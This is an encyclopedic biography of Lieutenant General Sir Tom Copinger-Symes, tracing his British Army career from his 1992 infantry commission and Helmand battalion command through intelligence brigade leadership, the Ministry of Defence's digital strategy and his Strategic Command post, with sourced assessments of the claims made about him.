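# Tom Copinger-Symes: British Army career, 1992 to 2026

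## Infantry service from 1992 to command in Afghanistan

Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes is a retired British Army officer. His highest post was Deputy Commander of UK Strategic Command, which ran the military capabilities shared by the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force. He held it from May 2022 to November 2025 and left the Army on 22 May 2026. He served largely as an infantry officer until 2012, and from 2014 his posts mostly involved intelligence, data and digital systems.

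### Ranks, honours and Strategic Command

A major in the British Army typically commands a company of about a hundred soldiers. A lieutenant colonel, the next rank up, commands a battalion of roughly 500 to 700 people, and for many infantry officers this command determines how high they are promoted. Full colonels seldom command troops and more often run part of a headquarters. A brigadier commands a brigade, which is several battalions with their supporting units, and a major general commands a division of several brigades. A lieutenant general nominally commands a corps of two or more divisions, but the British Army is too small to need many corps commanders, so most of its lieutenant generals hold senior posts in large headquarters, as Copinger-Symes did.

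He received four honours, each ranking above the last. The first was the Queen's Commendation for Valuable Service (2008), which is worn as a silver oak leaf on the campaign medal and adds no letters to the holder's name. He was then made an Officer (OBE, 2012) and later a Commander (CBE, 2017) of the Order of the British Empire. Someone promoted within the order drops the lower set of letters, so his title in the government's official biography is *Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, without the OBE. In 2025 he became a Knight Commander of the Order of the Bath (KCB), a smaller and more senior order, which gave him the title "Sir".

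The Ministry of Defence set up Joint Forces Command in 2012 to manage functions that no single service could sensibly own, such as defence intelligence, cyber operations, military medicine and the headquarters that runs overseas operations. It renamed the command Strategic Command in December 2019 and Cyber and Specialist Operations Command on 1 September 2025, about two months before Copinger-Symes stepped down.

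### From the Royal Green Jackets to The Rifles

Copinger-Symes went to the University of Warwick on an Army cadetship, under which the Army supported a student who agreed to serve as an officer afterwards. He commissioned into the Royal Green Jackets in 1992, according to the biography that accompanies Team Defence's podcast episode *An Interview with Major General Tom Copinger-Symes CBE* (2020). The Green Jackets were an infantry regiment that had existed in that form since 1966. A British infantry regiment's battalions are the units that go to war, and an officer keeps the regiment's cap badge for years while moving between those battalions and jobs elsewhere.

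Copinger-Symes spent his first fifteen years in the Royal Green Jackets. On 1 February 2007, the Army merged that regiment with the Light Infantry, the Devonshire and Dorset Light Infantry, and the Royal Gloucestershire, Berkshire and Wiltshire Light Infantry to form The Rifles. His official biography uses the later name for this period, describing his early career as service "with The Rifles", perhaps because he was also the regiment's Colonel Commandant, or honorary head, by the time it was written.

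There is little else on the public record about those years. Both biographies list operations in Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Kosovo, but neither dates a tour or describes what he did on it. The Kosovo tour almost certainly began no earlier than June 1999, when NATO troops entered the province. Between tours, on dates not given, he worked on operations and strategy at the Ministry of Defence in London and at the Permanent Joint Headquarters in Northwood, from which Britain runs its campaigns abroad. According to Team Defence, his staff work covered long-running campaigns, counter-terrorism, resilience within the UK and "defence engagement", the Ministry's phrase for using the armed forces to build relations with other countries.

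### Iraq and the Queen's Commendation

The record is firmer from 2007, when he deployed to Iraq as a major in the new regiment, late in the British campaign. British troops left their last base inside Basra city that September, and in December they handed responsibility for security in Basra province to the Iraqi authorities.

The London Gazette (2008), the state's official journal, announced his Queen's Commendation for Valuable Service on 25 July 2008, for the period from 1 October 2007 to 31 March 2008. Thirteen people received the same commendation for those six months, including a Territorial Army private, a chaplain and a Ministry of Defence civilian. The Gazette printed the names without citations, so it is unclear from the entry what he did to earn the award.

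### 5 RIFLES in Helmand

His next campaign, in Afghanistan, is far better documented. From November 2011 to April 2012 he commanded the 5th Battalion of The Rifles (5 RIFLES) in Helmand, the southern province where most British troops served. The tour was part of HERRICK 15, one of the Army's numbered six-month rotations, which took their name from the codename for British operations in Afghanistan. He later argued that British forces had made poor use of their data in both Afghanistan and Iraq.

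The battalion came from Paderborn in Germany, where it had trained to fight with armoured vehicles. *R.I.P* (2011), a blog's copy of a Ministry of Defence death notice, describes how one young soldier in the battalion prepared. He learned the Warrior armoured vehicle, spent six weeks on a vehicle exercise in Canada in late 2010, and did not train specifically for Afghanistan until the first half of 2011. In Helmand, the soldiers did almost everything on foot.

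As a lieutenant colonel, Copinger-Symes led Combined Force Nahr-e Saraj (South), a battlegroup named after the district where it worked. A battlegroup is built around one battalion, with troops from other units added. Some idea of the force's scale comes from neighbouring Nad 'Ali, where another lieutenant colonel had 1,000 men and women under his command a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Royal Irish troops praise Afghan partners*. Five men of 1 RIFLES, the sister battalion that held Copinger-Symes's area the previous summer, were killed there between May and September 2011, according to the ministry's list of British deaths in Afghanistan.

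The fullest account of the tour is a long email published on a blog on 3 January 2012 as *Life in Nahr-e-Saraj*. The blogger attributed it only to "the Colonel of 5 Rifles", a friend and former colleague. In everyday Army speech, a battalion's colonel is its commanding officer, and Copinger-Symes held that post at the time. The writer also refers to himself as the commanding officer and mentions having been in Iraq. Copinger-Symes very probably wrote the email, but it is unsigned and the attribution rests on the post he held.

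#### The ground and the people

The colonel wrote from Patrol Base 2 shortly before Christmas, six weeks after setting up there. The base stood south-west of the town of Gereshk, between the River Helmand and the Nahr-e-Bughra Canal. Farmers had settled the southern part of the area in the seventeenth century, using water from the river. The northern part had been desert until the mid-twentieth century, when the canal and its irrigation ditches brought water. Control of water brought influence, and the colonel considered the *mirabs*, who managed the flow in each community, essential to its cohesion, along with the mullahs, tribal figures and village headmen.

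Opium poppy was the largest crop and the main source of cash, partly because it grew where water was scarce. The colonel called it an intractable problem linked to corruption, land rights and poverty. He agreed with the Afghan government that a country whose economy depended on an illegal drug would have no lasting security.

Copinger-Symes defined the battlegroup's task as protecting the population and helping to connect it to its government. Making that connection was difficult because people had so little reason to trust any government. He thought most of the insurgents were not ideologues. Some had no other prospect of work, and some mistrusted the authorities in Kabul or misunderstood why foreign troops were there. Many families had one son in the government's forces and another with the insurgents so that they could survive whoever won.

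#### Babaji, and what killing leaders achieved

Much of the early fighting took place in Babaji, which belonged to the civil district of Lashkar Gah but lay inside the battlegroup's military boundary. The Ministry of Defence's *Soldier honoured for storming insurgent position at 'Devil's Doorstep'* describes one action there in detail. On 10 November 2011 Colour Serjeant Tony Bramham's platoon came under fire about 100 metres from an enemy position it could not see. Bramham led his men forward to make the insurgents show themselves to a second patrol. When the firefight pinned the platoon down, he charged across ground that might well have held buried bombs. The insurgents ran, then counter-attacked and lost. According to his citation, the action gave his platoon the initiative in the area, and Bramham said that local support and joint patrols followed.

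According to the Ministry of Defence's *Apache strikes senior Taliban commander*, by early January the battlegroup and its Afghan partners had pushed the insurgents out of Babaji, helped the police build new checkpoints and handed them responsibility for security there. D Company then moved on to Kopak, an insurgent haven further north. During an operation there involving more than 40 Riflemen and Afghan troops, an Apache helicopter fired a missile that killed a gunman, who turned out to be a senior local commander. The company's fire support officer called it "a decisive blow to the insurgency here".

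In an email written a little earlier, the colonel claimed less for such strikes. He thought the insurgents' middle-ranking leaders were good because the poor ones were already dead. When his forces killed or captured a couple of them, the insurgents performed noticeably worse for some weeks, until the replacements had learned the job. The strikes were valuable because, in those weeks, a district governor could come and hear people's complaints, or the battlegroup could help set up a unit of Afghan Local Police, which would stop the insurgents from moving back in. If nothing of the sort happened, the opportunity was wasted. He thought the government had an advantage because the insurgents had very little to offer beyond intimidation and, at best, protection for the poppy crop. So he spent much of his own time drinking tea with elders, officials and Afghan commanders.

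Babaji fits this account fairly well, since the police checkpoints made a handover possible after the firefight was won. But the evidence comes from Ministry news stories written within a year of the events to report success, and they cannot show whether the police kept control of the area.

#### The warning about groupthink

The colonel applied the same reasoning to whose ideas he sought. About a dozen women were serving at Patrol Base 2, and he wrote that drawing ideas from a diverse group mattered in a conflict where killing provided only a small part of the solution. A Western army led mostly by "middle-aged white men" could slide into groupthink and stop questioning its own assumptions. For soldiers, he added, that usually meant falling back on "ever-increasing doses of organised violence". He wanted to keep "heresy and lateral thinking alive". He said some of the most important suggestions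 had come from unlikely people but gave no example, so it is hard to judge how much they changed what the battlegroup did.

#### Casualties

The email records the deaths of Private Thomas Lake, 29, and Rifleman Sheldon Steel, 20. Lake, whose Princess of Wales's Royal Regiment company was serving with the battlegroup, was killed by an explosion on patrol on 20 November 2011. In the Ministry of Defence's *Private Thomas Christopher Lake killed in Afghanistan*, Copinger-Symes, named as commanding officer, described Lake's checkpoint as one of the battlegroup's "most remote and rudimentary" posts, which he had visited ten days before. An improvised bomb killed Steel on a foot patrol in Babaji on 27 November. Capital FM's *Yorkshire Soldier Killed In Afganistan Named* carried Copinger-Symes's tribute to him as "the essence of a Delta Dog", the nickname for members of Steel's company.

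At least two of the battlegroup's soldiers were killed during the tour. The Ministry of Defence lists no other member of 5 RIFLES killed before the battalion went home, but it seldom states which battlegroup soldiers from other regiments, such as Lake, served in. Private Matthew Thornton of the Yorkshire Regiment died in Babaji on 9 November, but the colonel did not count him among his own dead, which suggests that Thornton served under another commander. There is no published figure for the wounded. According to the email, bombs and gunshots had caused equal numbers of casualties, and several men had reached the operating table at Camp Bastion, the main British base, within 30 minutes of being hit.

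#### Handover and the OBE

On Sunday 29 April 2012 the battlegroup handed its area to the 3rd Battalion of the Yorkshire Regiment in a ceremony at Patrol Base 2. According to the Ministry of Defence's *3 YORKS takes control of Nahr-e Saraj* (2012), Nahr-e Saraj was by then the only one of the three British districts in Helmand where foreign troops still led on security. Nad 'Ali and Lashkar Gah had already passed to Afghan control. Copinger-Symes called the tour successful and, "dare I say it, enjoyable", and credited the progress largely to the previous battlegroup.

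In September 2012 he received the OBE for his command. That month's operational honours covered Afghanistan from October 2011 to March 2012, and The London Gazette (2012) shows two other officers receiving the Distinguished Service Order, the award for leadership in combat, for the same period. The Ministry of Defence's *Operational Honours and Awards List* (2012) includes 106 people. Four of its seven Military Crosses went to members of The Rifles, although the list does not separate 5 RIFLES from the regiment's other battalions, and 2 RIFLES was also in Helmand that winter. Bramham and Lieutenant Robert Coates, who had commanded Private Lake's platoon, were Mentioned in Despatches. Major Matthew Baker, the commander of D Company, received the Queen's Commendation for Valuable Service, which Copinger-Symes had received for Iraq as a major.

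## Commanding intelligence and specialist troops, 2014 to 2019

Copinger-Symes had no technical background when he took command of a new brigade of intelligence specialists in April 2014, two years after leaving Helmand. He later traced his interest in information to the wars he had served in. In an interview that Mivy James (2020) published as *Defence's Digital Disruptor*, he said British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had done very well tactically, but their work had not always brought the "exponential benefits we might have hoped for". He thought they could have made much better use of their data.

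Copinger-Symes came to think that better use of data would have helped the forces understand the population and other audiences, and decide what effect to have on them. He also came to think that the forces needed to dominate the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes the radio frequencies soldiers use to communicate and to find or jam an enemy. In his view, they could also have treated cyberspace as another area in which to manoeuvre.

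His complaint about tactical success resembles the point in the Helmand email about killing insurgent leaders. But Copinger-Symes gave James no example of a decision that better data would have changed. He was also speaking eight years after the tour, when his job involved persuading senior officers to take data seriously, so he may have drawn the lesson more sharply in hindsight.

Copinger-Symes called himself a generalist in *Spotlight on Military Digitisation* (2020), a post on the blog of Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's digital organisation. He said his digital education began when he commanded a brigade and then a division alongside "the Army's smartest and most technical soldiers". There is no public explanation of why the Army chose an infantryman to lead them. One likely reason is that infantry and armoured commanders would be the new brigade's main customers, and he had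 recently been one.

### 1st ISR Brigade

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an enemy or an area. The Army planned a brigade for this work as part of Army 2020, a reorganisation that would leave it with about 82,000 full-time soldiers and 30,000 trained reservists. A team under Lieutenant General Nick Carter designed the new structure, which divided most of the fighting units between a force ready to deploy at short notice and another for longer commitments and work with foreign armies. Both forces would borrow specialists from a central pool called Force Troops Command.

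According to the British Army's *Transforming the British Army* (2013), the intelligence brigade in that pool drew specifically on lessons from Afghanistan. One version of the lesson, quoted in Shephard Media's *Interoperability challenge for ISR Brigade*, was that the British had been "very good at the target acquisition" in Iraq and Afghanistan but had not necessarily understood the broader picture. Target acquisition means locating something precisely enough to strike it, which an army can do well without knowing why people are fighting.

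The specialists who did this work belonged to several different regiments and corps. The 2013 plan put 16 of their units under one headquarters at Upavon in Wiltshire:

- Five regiments, two for surveillance and finding targets and three for flying uncrewed aircraft.
- A signal regiment for electronic warfare, which includes intercepting and jamming enemy communications.
- Seven military intelligence battalions.
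- Three organisations at Hermitage in Berkshire: a centre for combining intelligence from different sources, a unit of cultural specialists and a specialist military intelligence group.

Combining them matters because each usually has only part of the information. For example, a drone crew might film men digging beside a road while an electronic warfare team picks up a radio call nearby. An analyst who receives both reports, and knows who farms the land, has a better chance of telling bomb-layers from farmers clearing a ditch. If the reports go up separate chains of command, they may never be combined.

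The brigade existed mainly to prepare specialists and lend them out. Its headquarters supplied intelligence staff to divisional headquarters, and a fighting brigade could receive its own ISR group. According to DSEI's *Major General Matthew Jones OBE*, Jones led two such groups while commanding 4 Military Intelligence Battalion from 2015 to 2017. One supported the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade and the other NATO's Very High Readiness Joint Task Force, a multinational force that could begin deploying within days.

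Copinger-Symes "formed and commanded" the brigade, according to the speaker biography in Nimbus Ninety's *Pre-register to the British Army Digital Transformation Workshop*. That description is fair if "formed" means putting a plan into practice, because the Army had published the brigade's purpose and list of units nine months before he arrived. He took over in April 2014, and his rank of brigadier dated from 30 June. The Army formally established the brigade that September.

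Some 16 months later, Shephard Media reported that it had 19 units and 6,500 people, half of them reservists, and was still "finding its feet". Getting different organisations' equipment and procedures to work together was a particular problem. There is no published assessment of how far Copinger-Symes had solved this by the time he left in 2016, or of whether commanders in the field were getting better intelligence as a result.

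### Army Headquarters and the CBE

In June 2016 Copinger-Symes became Assistant Chief of Staff (Operations) at Army Headquarters in Andover, a post he held for little more than a year at most. The Permanent Joint Headquarters runs campaigns abroad, so the Army's own operations staff mostly provide the troops. Broadly, they track the Army's commitments at home and overseas, work out which units can take on new ones, and issue the orders that get those units ready. Team Defence lists the post but does not describe his work in it.

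He received the CBE in the Birthday Honours of June 2017. The published military entries don't include reasons for awards, but he had finished two years in command of the ISR brigade a year earlier, and the CBE probably recognised that work at least in part.

### The Information Manoeuvre project

According to later biographies, his next job was leading the Information Manoeuvre Project Team in 2017. Manoeuvre traditionally means moving forces into a position of advantage over the enemy. Information manoeuvre is the Army's term for gaining that advantage through information, including intelligence, communications, cyber operations and efforts to influence what people think and do.

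According to Nimbus Ninety, the Army's Board commissioned the project to explore the benefits of integrating the Army's information and digital capabilities, and to find new ways of fighting that used digital technology. The project was much broader than the ISR brigade, which had brought together the people who collected and interpreted information. It also included those who carried information around the battlefield and those who used it against an opponent.

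The team does not appear to have published its findings, so it is impossible to check its recommendations against what the Army did next. The idea of information manoeuvre did catch on, and in autumn 2018 the British Army (2018) listed it among the subjects on which its professional journal, *The British Army Review*, particularly wanted articles.

According to the defence publication Defstrat, the Army built a Divisional Information Manoeuvre Group to work with the 3rd Division, its main armoured force. A brigadier led about 100 staff inside the divisional headquarters and around 2,000 people elsewhere, from patrols near the enemy to academics outside the theatre of operations. They covered electronic warfare, cyber, influence, communications networks, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They could also call on national intelligence resources in the UK. The Army tested the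 group between 2017 and 2019 in Warfighter, a series of large American command exercises, against opponents who were free to choose their own moves.

There is little evidence that this group resulted from the project. Defstrat does not mention Copinger-Symes, and the exercises began in the same year as his project, so the Army may have started work on the group before he reported. The Army also had not settled the wider idea by the time he moved on. *Performing Information Manoeuvre Through Persistent Engagement* (2020), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, still called for a new concept to guide how the Army competed with its opponents through information.

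### Force Troops Command

In December 2017 Copinger-Symes became General Officer Commanding Force Troops Command, with the rank of major general. The command was the largest formation in the Army 2020 design, and its specialist troops included his former brigade. He put its strength at 30,000 soldiers.

Most of the formation's soldiers went to war under other commanders, so the general's main responsibility was to have the right specialists trained and ready when those commanders needed them. These specialists included gunners, engineers, medics and military police as well as people who worked with information. His chief of staff was Matthew Jones, the former intelligence battalion commander, who had arrived in August 2017.

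The table shows the Army's 2013 plan for the command and the division to which the Army assigned each part in August 2019. By Copinger-Symes's time, 77th Brigade had replaced the Security Assistance Group.

| Part of the command | What it supplied | Division from August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st Artillery Brigade | Artillery, and coordination between ground and air forces | 3rd |
| 8 Engineer Brigade | Combat engineering, construction and bomb disposal | 1st, with one engineer group going to the 3rd |
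| 1st Signal Brigade | Communications for NATO and British rapid reaction forces | 6th |
| 11th Signal Brigade | Communications for divisions, brigades and emergencies in the UK | 6th |
| 1st ISR Brigade | Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 6th |
| 104 Logistic Support Brigade | Ports, movements and supplies for forces arriving overseas | 1st |
| 2nd Medical Brigade | Field hospitals | 1st |
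| 1st Military Police Brigade | Policing and investigations | Not in the announcement |
| Security Assistance Group, later 77th Brigade | Influence, media and stabilisation work | 6th |

### The renaming as 6th Division

On 1 August 2019 the Army renamed Force Troops Command as 6th (United Kingdom) Division. According to the government's announcement, *Army restructures to confront evolving threats* (2019), the division would concentrate on intelligence, counter-intelligence, information operations, electronic warfare, cyber and unconventional warfare. Lieutenant General Ivan Jones, who commanded the Field Army, said the boundary between conventional and unconventional warfare was blurring. He wanted forces that could compete with an opponent short of open war as well as fight a war.

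The division also gained the Specialised Infantry Group, whose five battalions included 4 RIFLES. According to Joint Forces News' *6th [United Kingdom] Division Reborn*, a senior officer who explained the thinking to defence reporters saw a gulf between what conventional troops and special forces could do, and wanted units to fill it.

*The Joy of Six* (2019), a post on the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, asked whether the Army was just reshuffling badges and titles, although its writer thought the move did reflect a change in how the Army expected to operate. The government gave sceptics some support by promising that personnel numbers, funding, cap badges and locations would not change. But the job of the general at Upavon did change. He no longer had to look after artillery, hospitals and ports, and could give most of his attention to information and unconventional warfare.

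Copinger-Symes had left by then. The London Gazette (2019) records that James Bowder took over Force Troops Command on 19 July, 13 days before the renaming. Bowder had commanded 1st ISR Brigade in 2018, according to IDGA's *Battlefield isr in the British army* (2018). Jones stayed on as chief of staff of the new division.

Several biographies do not make clear that Copinger-Symes led Force Troops Command before it became 6th Division. The speakers' agency page JLA's *Tom Copinger-Symes* wrongly lists 6th Division among his commands. His official biography, *Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, joins the two names with a slash. A conference biography, SSPD's *Defence Keynote Speaker*, is more exact, with "Force Troops Command - now 6th (UK) Div".

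It is harder to establish how much of the change was his idea. The public announcement, made by his superior, Ivan Jones, does not name him. Nimbus Ninety credits him with "pioneering the Army's response to a new era of great power competition" and describes the renaming as the culmination of that work. The company is not an independent source, because he had sat on its advisory board since 2018 and event organisers usually print what a speaker's office sends them. Still, he very probably contributed to the design, since the Army must have done most of the planning while he was in command, and the new division kept much the same mix of specialists that his 2017 project had examined.

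The Army had already selected Copinger-Symes for another job at its headquarters when he got the chance to interview for the newly created post of Director of Military Digitisation. He took up the post in August 2019.

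## Director of Military Digitisation, 2019 to 2022

Copinger-Symes started his new job with no staff, no office and no desk. He told Defence Digital that this was "a bit of a shock" after Force Troops Command. Six months into the job, he had a team of seven.

The ministry had created the post partly to put a serving officer on the leadership team of its Chief Information Officer, Charlie Forte, who ran Defence Digital. All the other members were civilians, some career civil servants and others from industry.

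Copinger-Symes described two duties. He was the team's "military conscience", reminding the technologists how the forces operated and fought. He was also the "digital conscience" of the senior commanders, explaining what technology could do for them. He told James (2021), in *Unleashing the power of data for the military*, that he had a degree in English literature and tried to understand a technology only well enough to explain it in plain English.

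He had so few people to command that he had to work mostly by persuasion. He compared defence to a Grade I listed building, the most strictly protected category of historic building in England. He thought people cared so deeply about the armed forces that they could get stuck with one idea of how to fight. He told James that "yelling from the sidelines" would not speed anyone up.

### The three teams

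In early 2020 he was setting up three small teams:

- C4I Joint User, named after command, control, communications, computers and intelligence, worked out which digital systems people across the forces needed and which should come first.
- A group of senior responsible owners, who answer for a major programme's results, covered systems that forces take on operations. Their programmes included Skynet 6, the next generation of military communications satellites, and New Style of IT (Deployed), which supplies computing and communications in the field.
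- The Defence Digital Service was a handful of specialists, mostly from outside defence, who diagnosed and solved particular problems. He called them "digital ninjas".

Copinger-Symes said the specialists taught him some patience. He liked to propose a solution as soon as he saw a problem, and they would tell him they had not yet worked out what the problem was. They used agile development, which means studying what users need, building a rough version, and testing and changing it. He thought any infantryman would recognise the first stage as reconnaissance, since a battlegroup sends scouts down several routes before it commits to one.

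By July 2020 he was also director of strategy, and RUSI's video interview *Defence Digital* lists him as Director Strategy and Military Digitisation. The strategy role covered Defence Digital's goals, the money and people it needed, and how it would use them. It gave him a direct part in the strategy that the ministry published the following year.

### Doing things better and doing better things

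Copinger-Symes used "digitisation" to mean doing an existing task better with digital tools, and "digitalisation" to mean rethinking how the forces operate and fight once they understand what the tools can do. He summed these up as "doing things better" and "doing better things", and treated research into emerging technology as a further step.

For example, a headquarters that swaps its paper map for a screen can plot the same reports faster. If every unit's position and ammunition stocks reach the screen automatically, the headquarters may need far fewer people to collect reports. It could then split into small groups that are harder for an enemy to find.

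He expected many people in the forces to find the second kind of change hard. They were used to thinking of military capability as large pieces of hardware, built to requirements that might be 10 or 20 years old and described by armour thickness or engine size. He thought software would increasingly matter more.

### The Digital Strategy for Defence

The Ministry of Defence published its *Digital Strategy for Defence* (2021) on 27 May 2021. The strategy said that data sat in separate organisations and contracts where others could not easily get at it, and that the core technology was fragmented, insecure and out of date. It also said that the ministry lacked critical skills and that its processes and culture belonged to the industrial age. *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), a review by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that ordering basic goods such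 as boots involved 29 information systems and 23 people.

The ministry set three goals for 2025: a Digital Backbone to carry data between all parts of defence and its partners, a Digital Foundry to build software and analytical tools that used the data, and a skilled digital workforce operating to common standards. By 2030, it wanted people anywhere in the armed forces or the ministry to be able to find and use the data they needed without barriers.

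The ministry counted people, processes and data as parts of the Backbone, along with networks, cloud computing and the gateways between systems. Much of the work was therefore getting many organisations to follow the same rules. That made it difficult to say when the Backbone would be finished, or how much of it existed at any given time.

The ministry planned to invest an additional £1.6 billion over ten years. This matches its request to the Treasury, which was £1,125 million for digital transformation and £480 million for cyber defence. The Treasury granted £85 million less, and too little of the money was available in the early years. The Foundry needed a further £260 million. By March 2022 the ministry considered the strategy fully funded, at £1.84 billion.

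Even so, £1.6 billion over a decade is £160 million a year, less than 4% of the £4.4 billion the ministry was already spending annually on digital systems. The strategy could succeed only if the ministry also changed how it spent its existing digital budget.

### From a sensor to a weapon

The ministry summarised the Backbone's military purpose as "connecting any sensor to any effector via any decision-maker". An effector is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile or a radio jammer.

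Suppose a Royal Air Force drone films an enemy missile launcher, and the nearest weapon in range is an Army rocket battery. If the two services' systems cannot exchange data, an analyst has to phone or write to an Army headquarters, where someone enters the location again, and the launcher could easily have moved by then. Copinger-Symes recalled in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) that when he joined the Army, a liaison officer might carry such information across a headquarters on paper.

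With a working Backbone, the same information would travel roughly as follows:

1. The drone's system labels the image with a time and place, in a format that every service can read.
2. A network carries it to shared cloud storage, passing through gateways that control what can move between different levels of security.
3. Software compares it with other reports, such as an intercepted radio call, and alerts the headquarters.
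4. A commander sees the launcher on a screen, along with the weapons that could reach it, and decides whether to strike.
5. The order and coordinates go straight to the rocket battery's own system, and nobody has to type them in again.

Most of the saving comes from the steps before and after the commander's decision. The same links would carry information back, so software engineers in Britain could update a ship's or vehicle's systems to counter a newly discovered threat.

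### The Digital Foundry and the Defence AI Centre

The Foundry linked digital teams across defence and gave them shared tools and services. At the DSEI arms fair in September 2021, according to Mönch's *UK is Good at Digital…*, Copinger-Symes said the Foundry's first important task was to provide "standards as a service". Defence standards were so hard to find and understand that many small companies gave up trying to work with the ministry. He wanted any company to be able to go online and find the standards it had to meet.

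The National Audit Office described one early success, a secure system for Afghan relocation cases that the Foundry and the Chief Data Office built in six weeks. The team handling the cases had relied on email, which led to a data breach in September 2021 that potentially endangered Afghans who had worked for British forces. The ministry reported that all the caseworkers could use the new system. A much larger breach still occurred in February 2022, when a defence official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants' details outside government systems. That breach became public only in July 2025.

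The Prime Minister announced the Defence AI Centre in 2020, and the 2021 strategy described it as part of the planned Foundry. By mid-2022 it had only recently assembled its core team. Lincoln (2023) reported in *Letter to Meg Hillier MP, Chair of the Public Accounts Committee* that it had reached full operating capability by August 2023. The Centre's job was to help the services find practical uses for AI, supply tools and expertise, and spread what worked. Copinger-Symes said it would depend on the wider digital system, since its tools could not reach users across defence without it.

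### Who created them

According to his official biography, Copinger-Symes was responsible for creating the Foundry and the Defence AI Centre. His speakers' agency, JLA, says he founded both and was responsible for the strategy.

Much of the strategy was probably his work. Developing it was part of his directorate's job, and the published text repeats the line about "doing better things" that he had used with James ten months earlier. The phrase is common in management, but he is probably the reason it appears in the strategy.

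His claim to have founded the Foundry and the Centre is weaker. Forte was accountable for delivering the strategy and led the whole organisation. By 2022 another member of Forte's team, the chief technology officer, oversaw both. The Foundry also grew out of existing groups of specialists in data, automation and AI.

In 2021 Copinger-Symes told James that his own job was to provide shared services that would let successful local projects spread, "hence the backbone and foundry". He probably helped design both bodies and win support for them, but saying he "founded" them gives him too much credit.

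### The National Audit Office review

The National Audit Office published its review in October 2022. It covered progress from the strategy's launch to 30 June 2022, so Copinger-Symes was director for nearly all of that period. The auditors interviewed all 16 chief information officers across defence and found that they supported the strategy or were trying to align with it. They also judged the strategy consistent with good practice.

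But the ministry had no overall plan for delivering it, only a separate plan for each programme, so the ministry could not readily show whether it was on track for 2025. It had set out similar problems and aims in strategy documents since 2009 without solving the problems.

The auditors also found that Forte was accountable for technology and data throughout defence but directly controlled only £2.7 billion of the £4.4 billion in annual spending. Some of the other chief information officers distrusted Defence Digital because of its record on projects, which encouraged their organisations to keep or build the kind of separate systems that a common Backbone was supposed to replace.

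Defence Digital was also short of specialists. By June 2022 it had hired 42 of the 151 it most needed. It completed 78% of its important project milestones in 2021-22, up from 57% the year before but only slightly above the 76% in 2019-20.

The government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority had publicly rated five of Defence Digital's major programmes. It rated three amber, for significant problems, and two red, meaning that successful delivery appeared unachievable. The red programmes, New Style of IT (Base) and MODNet Evolve, mainly concerned the ministry's core IT. Their ratings are less relevant to Copinger-Symes's own work, because his team of programme owners dealt with systems for deployed forces.

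### The hearing of 14 November 2022

Copinger-Symes had been Deputy Commander of Strategic Command for six months when the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, took evidence on the review. He appeared with Forte and the ministry's permanent secretary, David Williams, and second permanent secretary, Laurence Lee. The civilians answered most of the questions about money and delivery, while he spoke mainly about how the forces would use the technology.

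Anne Marie Morris MP asked what would happen if a crisis came before British and allied systems could work together. "All is not lost," Copinger-Symes replied. He said NATO still had common standards and the forces regularly practised workarounds. But he accepted that allied systems "probably" worked together less well than in the Cold War, and that the new aim of passing information between systems without a person relaying it was harder to meet.

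His most concrete example was a programme called R2D2. It brought together data on people and equipment so that planners could see how ready the forces were without requesting the information. Eventually it would let them compare responses to a crisis and advise ministers on the political, financial and military risks. He stressed that the programme was unfinished. When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked when it would model those options, he did not know and promised to find out.

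He said groups of senior cybersecurity specialists were serving as reservists, often for a weekend or two every few months. Strategic Command had already exceeded its official allowance of reservists and wanted permission to recruit more. He thought almost everyone in defence, "whether they are a general or a private soldier", needed better digital skills by 2025 and still better ones by 2030.

Asked about updating software on an aircraft carrier, he said the Backbone would carry threat data from the ship and new software to it. Crews would still need ways to operate when the connection failed, and an enemy might try to block an update or tamper with it.

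Forte and Lee accepted the central criticism about the missing plan. Forte estimated that 80% of the effort was going into foundations and 20% into using data, and wanted to nearly reverse those shares by 2025. Lee promised a working plan from 1 April 2023.

### The committee's report and later assessments

The Public Accounts Committee reported on 3 February 2023. In its *Time for MoD to fundamentally change the way it operates, says PAC* (2023), Hillier said the ministry was "frankly not up to the task it faces" and pointed to the two red-rated programmes. This criticism was fair to MODNet Evolve but harsher on New Style of IT (Base). Williams had told the committee that New Style of IT (Base) had supplied new laptops and communications during the pandemic, and that it might be rated red because the ministry had not reset its deadlines.

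The ministry accepted all the committee's recommendations in March 2023, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*. It cited its Digital Exploitation for Defence programme, which it had set up in July 2022 to produce early versions of useful tools and change how the organisation worked.

Some measures had improved by August. Paul Lincoln, Lee's successor, reported that Defence Digital had met 93% of its significant milestones in 2022-23. New Style of IT (Base) had moved to amber and was closing after delivering its benefits, although MODNet Evolve was still red. Progress on the Backbone looked slower, with 15 applications using its digital identity service against a target of 50 by 2025.

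The committee had also asked the ministry to explain by April 2023 how it would measure progress on the Backbone. The Ministry of Defence (2025) was still writing to the committee about that recommendation on 26 February 2025.

In October 2025, an MP asked about the "core digital platform" in the new Strategic Defence Review. The platform appears to cover much the same ground as the Backbone. The defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) replied in *Armed Forces* that its fundamental capabilities existed and were in use, but not at the scale required, and that they were not delivering integrated and innovative capabilities fast enough. The ministry had by then built important parts of the Backbone but, with less than three months of 2025 left, was very unlikely to meet its original target in full.

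## Deputy Commander of Strategic Command and retirement, 2022 to 2026

Copinger-Symes became Deputy Commander of UK Strategic Command and a lieutenant general on 18 May 2022, according to The London Gazette. He succeeded Lieutenant General Robert Magowan, who by 2024 was responsible for military capability at the Ministry of Defence's head office. The Gazette also shows that General Sir James Hockenhull became head of Strategic Command on 23 May.

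### The deputy commander's job

As Director of Military Digitisation, Copinger-Symes had a handful of staff and worked mostly by persuasion. He now had formal authority in a command that included Defence Digital and the Defence AI Centre, but his main task still depended on organisations he did not control. According to his official biography, *Lieutenant General Sir Tom Copinger-Symes KCB CBE*, he led the Integration Design Authority, which tries to make the three services' systems work with one another and with those of allies and other government departments.

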